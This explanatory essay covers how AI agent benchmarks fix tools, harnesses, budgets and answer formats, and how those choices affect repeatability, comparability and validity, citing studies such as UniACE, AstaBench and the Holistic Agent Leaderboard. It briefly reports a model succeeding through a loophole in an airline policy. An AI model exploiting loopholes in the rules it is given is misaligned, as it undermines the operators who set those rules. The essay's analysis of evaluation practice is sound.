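# Constrained tools and fixed answer formats in the evaluation of AI agents

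## How an AI agent is tested and what an evaluator can hold fixed

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act through tools, such as a web browser, a search engine or a command line, over many steps. Companies, universities and government institutes test agents by setting them tasks and marking the results. In many of these tests, every model gets the same short list of tools and must give its final answer in a set form, often one number or a few words, so that a program can mark it. As in any controlled experiment, keeping the conditions the same lets evaluators attribute a difference in scores to the models. Evaluators disagree about which conditions to fix and how well the scores reflect agents' ability to do the work people want from them.

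### The parts of a test

Testing a chatbot takes a prompt, a reply and a way to judge the reply, but an agent test has more parts. Some of the text the model produces is a request to use a tool, which is a function it can call, such as web search or a database query. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software around the model that builds the prompts, runs the tool calls, handles errors and determines when to stop. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as files, websites, services and simulated customers. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, and a scorer marks each run. The scorer can be a program, another model or a person. Most evaluators also cap the number of steps, the money spent or the number of tokens, which are the word fragments that models read and write.

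The effects of the model and the harness on a test result are hard to separate. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that a model may finish a long task in a harness that tracks progress and retries failed actions, but never finish the same task in a simpler harness. Reporting only that a model scored 60% on an agent test therefore leaves out much of what produced the score.

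Evaluations may also differ in what the scorer can examine. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the transcript as the full record of a run and the outcome as the state of the environment when the run ends. A flight-booking agent can write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. When the task is to answer a question, there is usually no such state to inspect, so a scorer that ignores the transcript can assess only the final answer.

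### One run from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator asks for the combined height, in metres, of the highest mountains in Scotland, Wales and England. A careful person would make three searches and add the results. Ben Nevis is 1,345 metres high, Snowdon 1,085 and Scafell Pike 978, which makes 3,408.

Before a test runs, the evaluator words the question and chooses the model's settings. A question about the height of Ben Nevis, for example, ought to name a source or a date, because Britain's mapping agency raised the official figure from 1,344 to 1,345 metres in 2016 and older pages still give the lower one. The settings include how long the model may reason before acting and how much randomness is allowed in its choice of words.

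The harness sends the model the question, some instructions and the list of tools. If one model comes with its maker's own search service and another has only a plain page reader, a gap between their scores may be due to the tools. Giving both models the same short list of tools removes most or all of that difference. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, point out that model providers accept tool descriptions in different formats. Even a shared calculator may need a separate description for each model, so the evaluator also has to hold fixed the rules for converting descriptions from one format to another.

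When a model searches the live web for Ben Nevis, the results may differ from one day to the next because somebody has edited a page or a site has begun to block automated visitors. A snapshot, which is a stored copy of web pages or tool results, removes this variation by giving every model the same page. The harness still determines how much of the page the model receives, and which parts of the run's record are dropped when it exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at once.

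Suppose the search for Scafell Pike returns an error. The harness might retry without telling the model, show it the error, or end the run, and the same model could score differently under each policy. A model might also make ten further searches to cross-check the heights. A step limit gives every model the same maximum number of calls, but somebody has to choose that number. Chlebus lists 10, 50 and unlimited tool calls among the possible settings for a search agent in *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluations*. A limit of four calls would be enough for the mountain question if every call succeeded, but would leave no room to retry the failed search.

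The last thing an evaluator can fix is the format of the answer. Without a fixed format, a model might write "about 3.4 km", "3,408 m (11,181 ft)", or a paragraph with a caveat about the two heights of Ben Nevis, and a human marker would have to decide which of these to accept. If the answer must be a whole number of metres with no unit or comma, a program can compare 3408 with the stored answer, and no marker's judgement is needed. This format also excludes the caveat, which some readers would have found the most useful part. A model that remembered all three heights from its training and never searched gets the same mark as one that looked them up.

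### Four aims

These constraints are meant to serve at least four different aims, and a test can meet some of them and fail the others. People tend to give only one reason for all the constraints, which is that they make a test "rigorous".

*Repeatability* means that the same set-up gives the same result. Fixing the set-up does not guarantee this, because a model's choice of words is partly random. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, in which the same agent frequently produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. This matters when an agent has to work every time. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p*, and its runs are independent, it succeeds on all of *k*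 runs with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. In Anthropic's example, a 75% success rate gives about a 42% chance of three successes in three runs. A snapshot removes the variation that comes from the web but not the variation that comes from the model, so an evaluator who wants a stable score has to run each task several times.

*Reproducibility* means that another team can get the result from the published description. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) uses the common definition that the code and data released with a paper should be enough to reproduce its results. A laboratory's test can be perfectly repeatable even if nobody else can reproduce it, for instance because the paper omits how the harness treats a failed search.

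*Comparability* means that the evaluator can attribute a difference in scores to the models. Zhu and colleagues imagine two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). If both ran in the same set-up, the evaluator can use the four-point gap to compare the models. If each ran inside an agent that its developers had tuned for it, the gap is between two complete systems, and nobody can say how much of it is due to the model. Some evaluators match conditions closely. The tests in Hugging Face's *Is it agentic enough?* used the same coding agent and identical hardware for every run. Even then, the result is still conditional on the set-up. Zhu and colleagues liken it to a wind tunnel test, in which engineers compare two wings under matched airflow and learn how they behave in that airflow.

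*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. The mountain question could be repeatable, reproducible and comparable and still be a poor measure of research skill, because a model can pass it from memory or fail it for a comma in its answer. Zhu and colleagues say that controlling the conditions does not establish validity, which is a separate requirement.

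Gains on the other three aims can reduce validity, because each constraint removes something that may be part of the ability being tested. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) concede that some questions in *GAIA*, a benchmark of short-answer questions for AI assistants, carry so much detail that they seem unnatural. The detail is meant to guarantee a single correct answer. A real user would ask something vaguer, and a good assistant would cite its sources or pick the most trustworthy one, which a program cannot easily mark.

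Fixing the harness or the budget can also understate what a model can do. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.5 did better on simulated hacking exercises when the harness condensed the earlier part of a long run and kept what mattered, so a standard harness without that feature would have understated the model's ability. OpenAI also cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. A low cap in such a test treats all the models equally, but the scores are misleading if readers take them for the most each model can do. Fixed marking can also reject good work. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

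I would not conclude that control and validity are always at odds.

An evaluator choosing between two models for an existing product can fix that product's harness without losing validity, because the chosen model will run in that harness. Leaving conditions loose can also reduce validity, when people read a score as a measure of intelligence but it comes mostly from a better search service.

### Where the constraints came from

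The earliest browsing agents had few tools because their makers had to build each one by hand for a model that could only read and write text. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only browser with ten commands, including searching, following a link, scrolling and quoting a passage. Any other output was an invalid action but still counted toward the limit, which was 100 actions in the evaluation. The model answered in free-form paragraphs, which people judged. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave their agent only three actions: search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on the page, and finish with an answer. They stopped the agent after five or seven steps, depending on the benchmark. They deliberately used a search tool much weaker than the best available, to force the model to find things by reasoning. On one of their benchmarks, a program marked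 the answers by exact match, but 29% of the failures they sampled were correct answers that did not match the stored label.

GAIA, a benchmark from 2023, fixed the answers but left the choice of tools open. Its 466 questions each have one short correct answer, and an instruction tells the model to finish with a set phrase followed by a number, a few words or a list. Two more people independently answered every question to check that it had only one answer, and 68% of the questions needed no changes. Mialon and colleagues left the tools open because they thought that closed environments risk measuring how well an assistant has learned particular interfaces. This made the results harder to reproduce. They had to choose GPT-4's plug-ins by hand, and the plug-ins kept changing or disappearing from the store, so they described the resulting score as an estimate of the model's potential that others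 could not easily reproduce. The live web adds further noise, and *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses GAIA as a natural example of a test on which a model can get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) fixed the environment in *WebArena*. They built working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, filled them with data from real sites, and wrote scripts to reset them to the same starting state. They argued that live sites make fair comparison difficult because they change unpredictably and use CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that keep automated visitors out. Agents used a set list of browser actions to attempt 812 tasks. The best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of them, compared with 78.24% for people. On GAIA, also in 2023, the AI score was 15%, compared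 with 92% for people, but two years later several agents had passed 60% on its public questions.

By 2024 there were more than a dozen agent benchmarks and little agreement on how to use them. Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton re-ran published agents and found problems with both cost and scoring. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, they compared elaborate agents with a simple method that retries whenever the model's code fails the example tests, adding a little more randomness each time. The best elaborate agent was not significantly more accurate than this method, and one elaborate agent cost over 50 times as much. They concluded that accuracy alone cannot identify progress, because anyone can raise it by spending more on retries.

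Kapoor and colleagues give five reasons why results did not reproduce. First, benchmark developers wrote marking scripts that assumed a certain design of agent, so other developers wrote their own. Second, teams reused benchmarks meant for models alone and altered them to suit agents. Three HumanEval problems lack example tests, for instance, and some teams dropped those problems while another added tests. Third, cost discouraged repeated runs, and few papers gave error bars. Even with a cap of $4 a task, one run of a benchmark with over 2,000 programming tasks can cost more than $8,000. Fourth, test environments had hidden effects on results. WebArena's forum limits how often a user may post, so an agent that attempts the posting tasks one after another is much more likely to fail them. Fifth, without a standard procedure, bugs went unnoticed, including in the evaluations of two agents whose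 developers had marked some failed tasks as successes. Many published scores were higher than the best of the five runs that Kapoor and colleagues made.

Better standards would fix most of the problems on that list, but not another one described in the same paper. STeP, the top agent on WebArena at the time, completed 35.8% of the tasks, more than double the rate of the best agent in the original WebArena paper. Its developers had hard-coded procedures for the benchmark's tasks, such as reaching a user's profile by adding a fixed ending to the web address. This works every time on a site that never changes. Kapoor and colleagues did not fault the developers, who had set out to solve known tasks, but a buyer who took 35.8% as a forecast for the changing web would be misled. They proposed holding back tasks that developers have not seen. Seven of the 17 agent benchmarks they examined had no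 held-back tasks and no stated plan to add them.

Official bodies have since begun working on standards. UK AISI standardised its experiments on elicitation, which aims to get the best performance from a model, to make them "more reproducible, comparable, and analysable". Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers how to design, code, run and debug automated tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which opened draft guidelines for comment in January 2026, states that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

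Evaluators disagree about what to standardize. Some would give every model the same tools, harness and answer format, arguing that otherwise no one can attribute a difference in scores to the model. Others would test complete agents with the tools their developers chose, because those are what people use, and *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) accordingly lists each score by harness and model. Still others would give agents long, open-ended tasks in real settings and closely examine what they did, because much of the work people want from agents does not end in a one-line answer.

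## The case for giving every model the same tools and answer format

Evaluators who want every model to run under the same conditions reason that a score depends on the model, harness, environment, scorer and budget together. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, represents an agent as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the harness, and treats performance as a property of the pair. An evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about M therefore needs a fixed-harness protocol, in which every model runs in the same harness with the same tools.

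One question from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool use, illustrates why proponents insist on a common setup. It asks who, in April 2025, was headmistress of the school attended by the football coach whose team holds the record for Olympic women's titles. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the question to Gemini 2.5 Flash in two harnesses, with the same live web and the same search tools. In BFCL's own harness, the model made three searches, found the coach, Emma Hayes, and answered "I do not know" with 17 of its 20 steps unused. In the other harness, it began with the same three searches, kept going, and gave the right name after five steps in one version of the test and eight in another.

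The two harnesses differ in several ways. BFCL's instructions for this question are three sentences about the form of the answer, and they allow "I do not know" as a reply. The other harness has a prompt of about 120 lines, including a worked example of a multi-stage search. It accepts an answer only through a special tool call, so a model that merely writes that it does not know can get another turn. All of these things changed at once, so nobody can tell from the runs which of them mattered, and with only a few runs of one model, chance may have affected the results. Still, Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure on this question clearly does not depend on the model alone.

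Most benchmarks, like BFCL, come with their own prompts, memory formats, retry rules and stopping rules. A model's scores across several benchmarks therefore depend on both how good the model is and how well it happens to suit each setup.

### One harness for seven benchmarks

In UniACE, Zhu and colleagues try to separate the parts of those packages. They rebuilt seven existing benchmarks to run in a single harness, covering 24 domains from database queries to airline customer service.

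Each benchmark is divided into instructions, tools and an environment. The instructions are the tasks. Each task has an expected result and sometimes a reference sequence of tool calls, and the agent sees neither. The tools are Python functions with written descriptions and declared input types, which software converts into the format that models read. The environment is the files, databases or services on which the agent acts. The benchmark's own system for running a model, such as its retry rules and its method of recording earlier steps, is removed.

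The shared harness replaces that machinery. Every model gets prompts built from the same templates from smolagents, an open-source library for building agents. Every model also gets the same error messages and a limit of 20 steps, and makes tool calls one at a time. The evaluators set the randomness of each model's word choice to zero.

Before each task the system makes a fresh copy of the environment. If *E<sub>t</sub>* is the state of that copy after *t* steps and *a<sub>t</sub>* is the agent's next action, the new state is

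*E<sub>t+1</sub>* = δ(*E<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*),

where δ stands for the rules of the environment. Nothing from any other task enters the formula. This rules out the trouble on WebArena's forum, where an agent's earlier posts could make its later tasks fail. For tasks that depend on the web, the system can also swap live access for a snapshot.

The scoring keeps each benchmark's own definition of success, because a new marking rule would be one more thing that could move the scores. Some tasks need a correct answer, some need a correct change to the environment, and some need both. To check the environment, the system replays the reference tool calls from the same starting state and tests whether the agent's final state matches the result. When a task needs both, its score is the product

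TCS = *S*<sub>out</sub> × *S*<sub>env</sub>,

where *S*<sub>out</sub> is the mark for the answer and *S*<sub>env</sub> is 1 if the states match and 0 if they do not. An agent that tells a customer her refund has gone through, without touching the database, gets 1 × 0 = 0.

Zhu and colleagues ran 15 models more than 400,000 times in all. Moving a benchmark into the shared harness raised some scores, lowered others and occasionally changed which of two models scored higher. Within the shared harness, the models were good at different things. On one set of single-turn function calls, Gemini 3 Flash scored 83.1% and GPT-5-mini 54.8%, but on a simulated telecoms help desk Gemini scored 35.1% and GPT-5-mini 79.9%. Both models used the same harness, so a difference between harnesses cannot explain this reversal, although the shared harness may have suited one model better on one kind of task.

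The shared harness also makes the models' token use comparable. On a set of lateral-thinking puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash scored 32.3% and GPT-5-mini scored 27.3%, but Gemini used 34 times as many input tokens, in some cases because it repeated itself without making progress. If each model had run in its own harness, the gap could have come from differences in how much earlier text the harnesses sent back to the model at each turn.

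Identical conditions can disadvantage some models more than others. Running out of steps made up 32.4% of the failure causes that evaluators assigned to GPT-5-mini and 24.5% of those assigned to DeepSeek-V3.2, so a limit of 40 steps might have helped these two more than the other models. Zhu and colleagues accept this, and describe the shared harness as an explicit condition of the experiment without claiming that it removes the harness's influence.

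### One library for every research agent

One research agent may beat another because it is better at research, or only because it has access to a better collection of papers. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) aims to separate these explanations. The suite, from the Allen Institute for AI, contains 11 benchmarks and more than 2,400 problems. Its tasks include finding papers, answering questions from them, rerunning published experiments, analysing data and taking a small project from an idea to a written report.

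For the literature tasks, the suite supplies tools that let an agent search a single body of scientific papers by topic, look for passages, or follow citations. The tools can hide everything published after a given date, and most of the literature benchmarks set one. In the paper-finding benchmark, for example, agents see nothing from 1 June 2025 or later, so later papers cannot change what counts as a good answer. The team also removed questions that an agent could not answer with the supplied tools. For coding and data tasks, the suite provides a standard notebook in which the agent runs Python.

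AstaBench does not exclude agents that bring their own tools. The leaderboard puts one of three labels on each entry:

| Label | What the agent uses |
|---|---|
| Standard | Only the supplied tools |
| Custom interface | The supplied date-limited search, possibly with extra tools of its own |
| Fully custom | Its own tools, without the supplied search |

A separate label shows whether the agent's code and its model's weights are open. The leaderboard also gives the cost of each entry, calculated from a frozen list of prices so that an agent doesn't appear to become cheaper when a provider cuts its rates. When the team updates the list, it recalculates the cost of every earlier entry.

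In October 2025 the team reported results for 57 agents. Among those that attempted every task, the team's own Asta v0 scored highest, at 53.0%, followed by a plain ReAct loop running GPT-5, at 44.0%. The same loop with GPT-5-mini scored 32% at about four cents a problem, less than a tenth of what the best agents cost. The best agent with both open code and an open-weight model scored 11.1%. On whole research projects, agents completed up to about 70% of the steps but almost never all of them. An agent that completes each step 70% of the time would finish a ten-step project only about 3% of the time, and the highest rate the team observed was 5%.

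Asta v0 is labelled "fully custom" and the ReAct loop "standard", meaning that they use different tools, so Asta v0's nine-point lead at the top of that table may reflect better planning, better tools or both. Only the model differs between the ReAct entries, so comparing them shows the model's effect more clearly. GPT-5 beat OpenAI's earlier model o3 by five points or less on most of the benchmarks, but by 24.8 points on one that asks agents to set up and run experiments from published papers.

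In tests by Bragg and colleagues, GPT-5 did much better than earlier models in the simple ReAct loop, but several of the team's specialised agents got worse when GPT-5 replaced an older model. Bragg and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's training may have suited it to ReAct-style work, which is now common, and made it less adaptable to other arrangements, but they did not test this. If they are right, a shared loop favours models trained for loops of that kind.

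### Little more than a shell

Another way to limit the harness's influence is to keep the harness minimal. The best-known example comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems that people reported in GitHub projects. The original set has 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects, and SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 that people checked for clear descriptions and fair tests.

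The SWE-bench leaderboard accepted any system. Some entries were simple loops, some retrieved relevant code before starting, and some made several attempts and reviewed them. The SWE-bench team considers all of these valid ways to fix a problem, but it had originally wanted to compare models, so it added a "Bash Only" leaderboard, on which every model runs in the same small harness, mini-SWE-agent. Bash is a command shell, a program that runs typed commands.

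The core of mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of code. It sends the model the problem, picks out the shell command in the model's reply, runs it, sends back the output, and repeats. It has no special tools for searching code or editing files, so the model must do both with shell commands.

A harness this small can do little to compensate for a weak model. In 2025, when the leaderboard was new, Claude Sonnet 4 had the top score of 65%, while more elaborate agents were getting about 70%, so the simpler setup lowered the top score on that benchmark by around five points at the time. A small harness is also cheap to run. After testing the GPT-5 models, the team noted that anyone could reproduce its GPT-5-mini figures for $18. "Bash Only" is now the default view of SWE-bench Verified on the SWE-bench site. Vals AI, which runs its own model tests, also chose a minimal harness with only a bash tool,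 because laboratories were reporting SWE-bench results by different methods. It has since archived the benchmark.

Terminal-Bench has a similar arrangement for general command-line work, such as compiling code, training a model or configuring a system. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with test programs that check the result, and comes with a reference agent, Terminus 2, that is not specific to any model. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), Terminus 2 prompts the model to give every reply as a JSON record (a set of labelled fields) containing an analysis, a plan, the commands to run and a statement of whether the task is complete. The harness then types the commands into a terminal session that stays open between turns.

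Researchers keep this agent fixed in several kinds of experiment. *On Data Engineering* used it to compare successive versions of a model. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) used it unmodified, with GPT-5.5, as the baseline that an automated research system would try to improve. The baseline solved 21 of 36 development tasks, and the researchers reserved the other 53 tasks for the final test. *Failure as a Process* (2026) ran seven models in each of three harnesses, including mini-SWE-agent and Terminus 2, to study how their runs fail. Terminal-Bench is now at version 2.1, which *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) dates to May 2026.

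Giving every model a shell fixes the interface but leaves the method open, since a program can do nearly anything through a shell. GAIA raises the concern that closed environments test how well an assistant has learned a particular interface. A shell partly answers this concern because the command line is a real interface that people use every day. But even minimal harnesses differ. Terminus 2 requires a four-part record and keeps one session open, whereas mini-SWE-agent requires a shell command and runs each one separately. A model that is bad at managing a long terminal session would be at a disadvantage only in Terminus 2. OpenAI's finding about condensing long runs is also especially relevant here, because minimal harnesses leave out features of that kind.

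### Changing one condition at a time

Besides ranking models, an evaluator can use controlled conditions to change one thing, hold the rest fixed, and see what happens. *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark built for this purpose.

It has 36 families of synthetic office tasks involving accounts, emails, files and calendars. One family asks whether to escalate an overdue case. The facts, the correct decision and the tools that do the work are the same throughout a family. A program then generates versions that differ in one respect:

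- the number of functions in the system's catalogue (32, 512 or 2,048), from which a search program picks 16 to offer the model
- the number of tools on the menu that the model sees (8, 32 or 128)
- the amount of work that the task requires
- the way in which the tools encode the records they return

Xu and colleagues tested 21 configurations, meaning models together with their providers and settings, in 26,576 scored conditions. Their main experiments limit every model to 1,024 tokens per reply, 128,000 tokens per run and two more tool calls than the minimum that the task needs. A program checks every run against nine criteria, including an exact answer, the exact set of cited records and no changes that the user did not ask for. It records which criterion failed first and which limit, if any, ended the run.

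In the main runs, agents succeeded 82.1% of the time. Lengthening the menu from 8 tools to 128 cut success by 12.3 percentage points (95% interval 9.9 to 14.6), even though the harness shortened the menu again after the model's first call to a relevant tool. When the long menu stayed in view, the loss was 17.5 points. The encoding of the records made little difference. Requiring more work had no detectable effect on average, but success fell by 30.6 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash and rose by 34.7 points for HY4 Preview.

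In the six configurations with the most cut-off replies, a long tool menu lowered scores mainly because the models ran out of tokens, not because they were confused and picked the wrong tool. Often a model had used its whole first reply on reasoning. With 128 tools on the menu, 411 runs hit the 1,024-token limit on a reply, and 391 of those ended before the model had called any tool. The team reran the six configurations side by side at that limit and at one sixteen times higher. The long menu lowered their scores by 43.7 points at the old limit and by 2.7 points at the higher one.

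I find this the best argument for controlled tests in the recent literature, because no ranking of models would have revealed it. It is also a warning to people who run such tests, because the same limit affected models differently. Eight configurations never had a reply cut off, and the long menu barely affected them. Of the 3,725 failures the program marked, 91.5% hit a limit or were stopped early because success within the limits had become impossible, and only 5.5% ended in a wrong conclusion. The program attributed 849 failures to tool selection, and in all of those runs the model had called no tool. In another test, success fell from 85% on tasks needing 14 calls to zero on tasks needing 30, roughly where the 128,000-token budget ran out. A reader who saw only the success rates might conclude that agents cannot manage 30 steps.

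Xu and colleagues recommend publishing the limits alongside the scores. Their own results need some qualification because the tasks are artificial, most cells of the main experiment have one run per configuration, and repeat runs differed 12.1% of the time. Providers also count tokens differently, so a limit of 1,024 tokens is not quite the same for every model. When the harness shortens the tool menu, it uses the answer key to decide which tools to keep, which no harness could do in real use.

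### Answers that a program can mark

The argument for a fixed answer format is largely practical. UniACE involved more than 400,000 runs, and a person who spent one minute grading each would need over 6,600 hours. A program that compares each answer with a stored one finishes almost instantly and costs almost nothing. It applies the same rule to every model, and another team can later apply that rule to the saved answers.

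Using a model as the judge is also fast, but it adds that model's errors to the score, and the judge's maker may change or withdraw it. The judge can also be one of the models being compared, as in UniACE, where Gemini 3 Flash graded the tasks that needed a judge and was one of the four newer models tested. ToolBottleneckBench avoids the problem by not using a judge. Grading programs make mistakes too, but people can read and correct them, and Xu and colleagues audited theirs.

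Zhu and colleagues had two people mark 300 runs, with a third to settle disagreements, and compared three model judges with the result. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.95, GPT-5-mini 0.93 and Qwen3-235B 0.91, while the two people agreed with each other at 0.97. The runs came from benchmarks that mostly have a known right answer or a definite test of success. On benchmarks like these, unreliable judging is a fairly weak reason to insist on fixed answers, and cost and permanence are better ones. Agreement might be lower for a long report.

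Fixing the answer format and fixing the tools are separate choices. AstaBench gives its agents standard tools, but only five of its 11 benchmarks use a program to mark answers. The other six, which cover paper-finding, long answers, literature tables, hypotheses and complete projects, use model judges with marking guides.

A fixed format can allow for more than a one-line answer. On SWE-bench, the agent submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code, and the scorer runs tests on it. On Terminal-Bench, the scorer tests what the agent has left on the machine. UniACE's comparison of final states works in a similar way. In each case, a program can mark long and complicated work, provided that somebody has written good tests beforehand. Writing those tests takes a lot of work, but they can then be reused with little effort. A required format does add a way to fail that has nothing to do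 with the task, like the stray comma in the mountain question.

### From one framework to several kinds of comparison

The most ambitious version of the case appeared in a February 2026 position paper by Zhu and colleagues, three of whose four authors also worked on UniACE. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM-Based Agent Evaluation* proposed that the whole field adopt a single evaluation framework. All benchmarks would have the three-part structure that UniACE later used, agents would run in a shared framework such as smolagents, and stored copies would replace the live internet and working databases. The paper held that the primary goal of all agent benchmarks was to evaluate the model's ability, which would make any effect of the harness on a score an error to remove.

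The authors saw two objections to a shared framework. It might favour the dominant way of building agents and penalise unusual designs, and a fixed environment is less realistic than the changing one in which agents work. They replied that the framework should keep growing to accommodate new designs and should standardise only the interfaces that matter for evaluation. They added that controlled tests would complement real-world use rather than replace it.

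The later version has a new title, *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, and a different thesis. Comparing models is now only one use of agent benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues say that an evaluator has to decide what is competing, which may be a model or a complete agent, and whether to hold the surrounding conditions fixed or vary them deliberately. The two decisions give four kinds of test:

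| What is competing | Conditions fixed | Conditions varied on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Which model does better in this harness? | Does the result hold in other harnesses or with other budgets? |
| A complete agent | Which agent does better under these rules? | Does the result hold when the web or the budget changes? |

Whether a component should be the same for every entrant depends on what is being compared. Suppose one team has written a routine that makes its agent plan before acting. In a comparison of models, either every model must have that routine or none may. If complete agents are being compared, the routine is part of the team's entry and deserves credit if it works. In the paper's analogy with motor racing, engineers can compare engines on a test bench, but a fast lap in a Formula 1 race also depends on the driver, the tyres and the strategy, so it does not prove that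 the engine is better.

The authors have given up much of their original position. They now call a better harness a legitimate advance, whereas the first version treated differences between harnesses as a source of error. They accept that tests of complete agents may use the live web. They say that a score from a shared harness is not "a harness-independent estimate of capability", so a wider claim needs tests in other harnesses. They also advise against combining the different kinds of results into a single ranking.

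They still claim that nobody can attribute a gap in scores to the models unless the evaluator matched the other conditions or varied them by design. The evidence from UniACE and ToolBottleneckBench supports this narrower claim well, and the claim is easier to defend than the original one. But evaluators must still choose a reference harness, and if Bragg and colleagues are right about GPT-5, that choice can favour some models.

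## The case for testing complete agents with their own tools

Evaluators who prefer to test complete agents doubt that any shared harness can be neutral. They would rather rank each model with the tools its developers picked for it.

One reason is that people use models inside products. Many programmers use Anthropic's models through its coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's models through its own, Codex. Each product has its own instructions, file-editing tools and way of planning a long job. A programmer choosing between them wants to know which product fixes more bugs, and a test that runs both models in a 100-line harness doesn't measure that.

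Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the quality of AI-written code ranks complete products. It covers 34 runs, each of a named model in a named harness, and gives the version because products change quickly. The top four entries are OpenAI models in Codex and an Anthropic model in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra holds two of those places, and it cost $3.87 for each stage of a problem at very high reasoning effort in Codex 0.153.3 and $1.33 at medium effort in Codex 0.159.2. Those figures are useful to a buyer, but a researcher can't tell how much of the difference comes from the effort setting and how much from the version.

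Training is another reason to test agents with their own tools. Guo and colleagues describe how developers increasingly train the model itself to plan, use tools, check its work and recover from errors, by having it practise in interactive environments. A model that has practised with one set of tools may perform worse with another, as Bragg and colleagues suspected of GPT-5 outside the ReAct loop. In tests on live websites for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude models did better in one browsing harness and OpenAI's models in another, so choosing either harness as the standard would have unintentionally favoured one company.

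### A leaderboard open to any harness

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, a team led from Princeton, released the leaderboard in October 2025. It standardises the conditions around the agent but not the agent itself. Developers enter by wrapping their agent in a single Python function that takes a task and returns answers, and they choose the prompts, tools, memory and retry rules inside it. The leaderboard's software supplies the task, runs the agent separately from the benchmark's files, records every model call, adds up the cost and marks the answers. It can spread the work over hundreds of rented machines, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours.

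The team then filled the leaderboard with 21,730 of its own runs, which tested nine models on nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. The benchmarks cover web navigation, coding, scientific work and customer service. Before this, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of the team's chosen models in the same harness. The team therefore ran many models in each harness, so the leaderboard contains a good number of fixed-harness comparisons even though its design doesn't require them.

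Most of the harnesses were specific to one benchmark. CORE-Agent, for example, has instructions written for CORE-Bench, which gives an agent the code and data from a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. SWE-Agent has special commands for finding and editing code. The team also built a general-purpose harness that used the same tools and prompts for every benchmark. They built it with smolagents, the library whose prompt templates UniACE later adopted. They ran it on three benchmarks but could compare it with a task-specific harness on only two, because the one for the third, an airline help desk, turned out to contain examples from the benchmark.

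The task-specific harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, the most difficult version of that benchmark, and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small subset of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24. If the harnesses were equally good and the comparisons independent, the task-specific harness would win nine or more of 12 about 7% of the time, and 11 or more about 0.3% of the time. The comparisons are not fully independent, because some involve the same model at two levels of reasoning effort, but the SWE-bench result in particular is hard to attribute to chance.

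This is good evidence that a general-purpose harness can understate models' abilities. It is weaker evidence for letting each company bring its own product, because the task-specific harnesses were written by researchers other than the models' developers. The pattern also may not hold everywhere, since the general-purpose harness has the top three places on GAIA on the current *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* site, with a best score of 74.5%.

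The site now lists 26,597 runs, but the team has stopped adding new models and is working on measures of reliability, such as how consistently an agent behaves. Before this change, one result had made the team doubt its use of standard harnesses.

### Two tests of the developers' own products

In late 2025 the team ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard in CORE-Agent, and it scored 42%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code and got 78%, which the team confirmed. The change of harness raised the number of tasks solved from 19 to 35 out of 45, before the team corrected marking errors that had hidden further successes. The Claude Code run also cost less. The leaderboard's page for *Claude Code* lists $87, while its page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists $169 for the run in CORE-Agent.

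The effect varied among other Anthropic models. According to the team's account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Claude Code raised Sonnet 4.5 from 44% to 62% and Sonnet 4 from 33% to 47%, but the older Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points higher with CORE-Agent. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard shows only one run for each of these figures, so the four-task gap for Opus 4.1 could easily be chance, though the 16-task gap for Opus 4.5 probably isn't.

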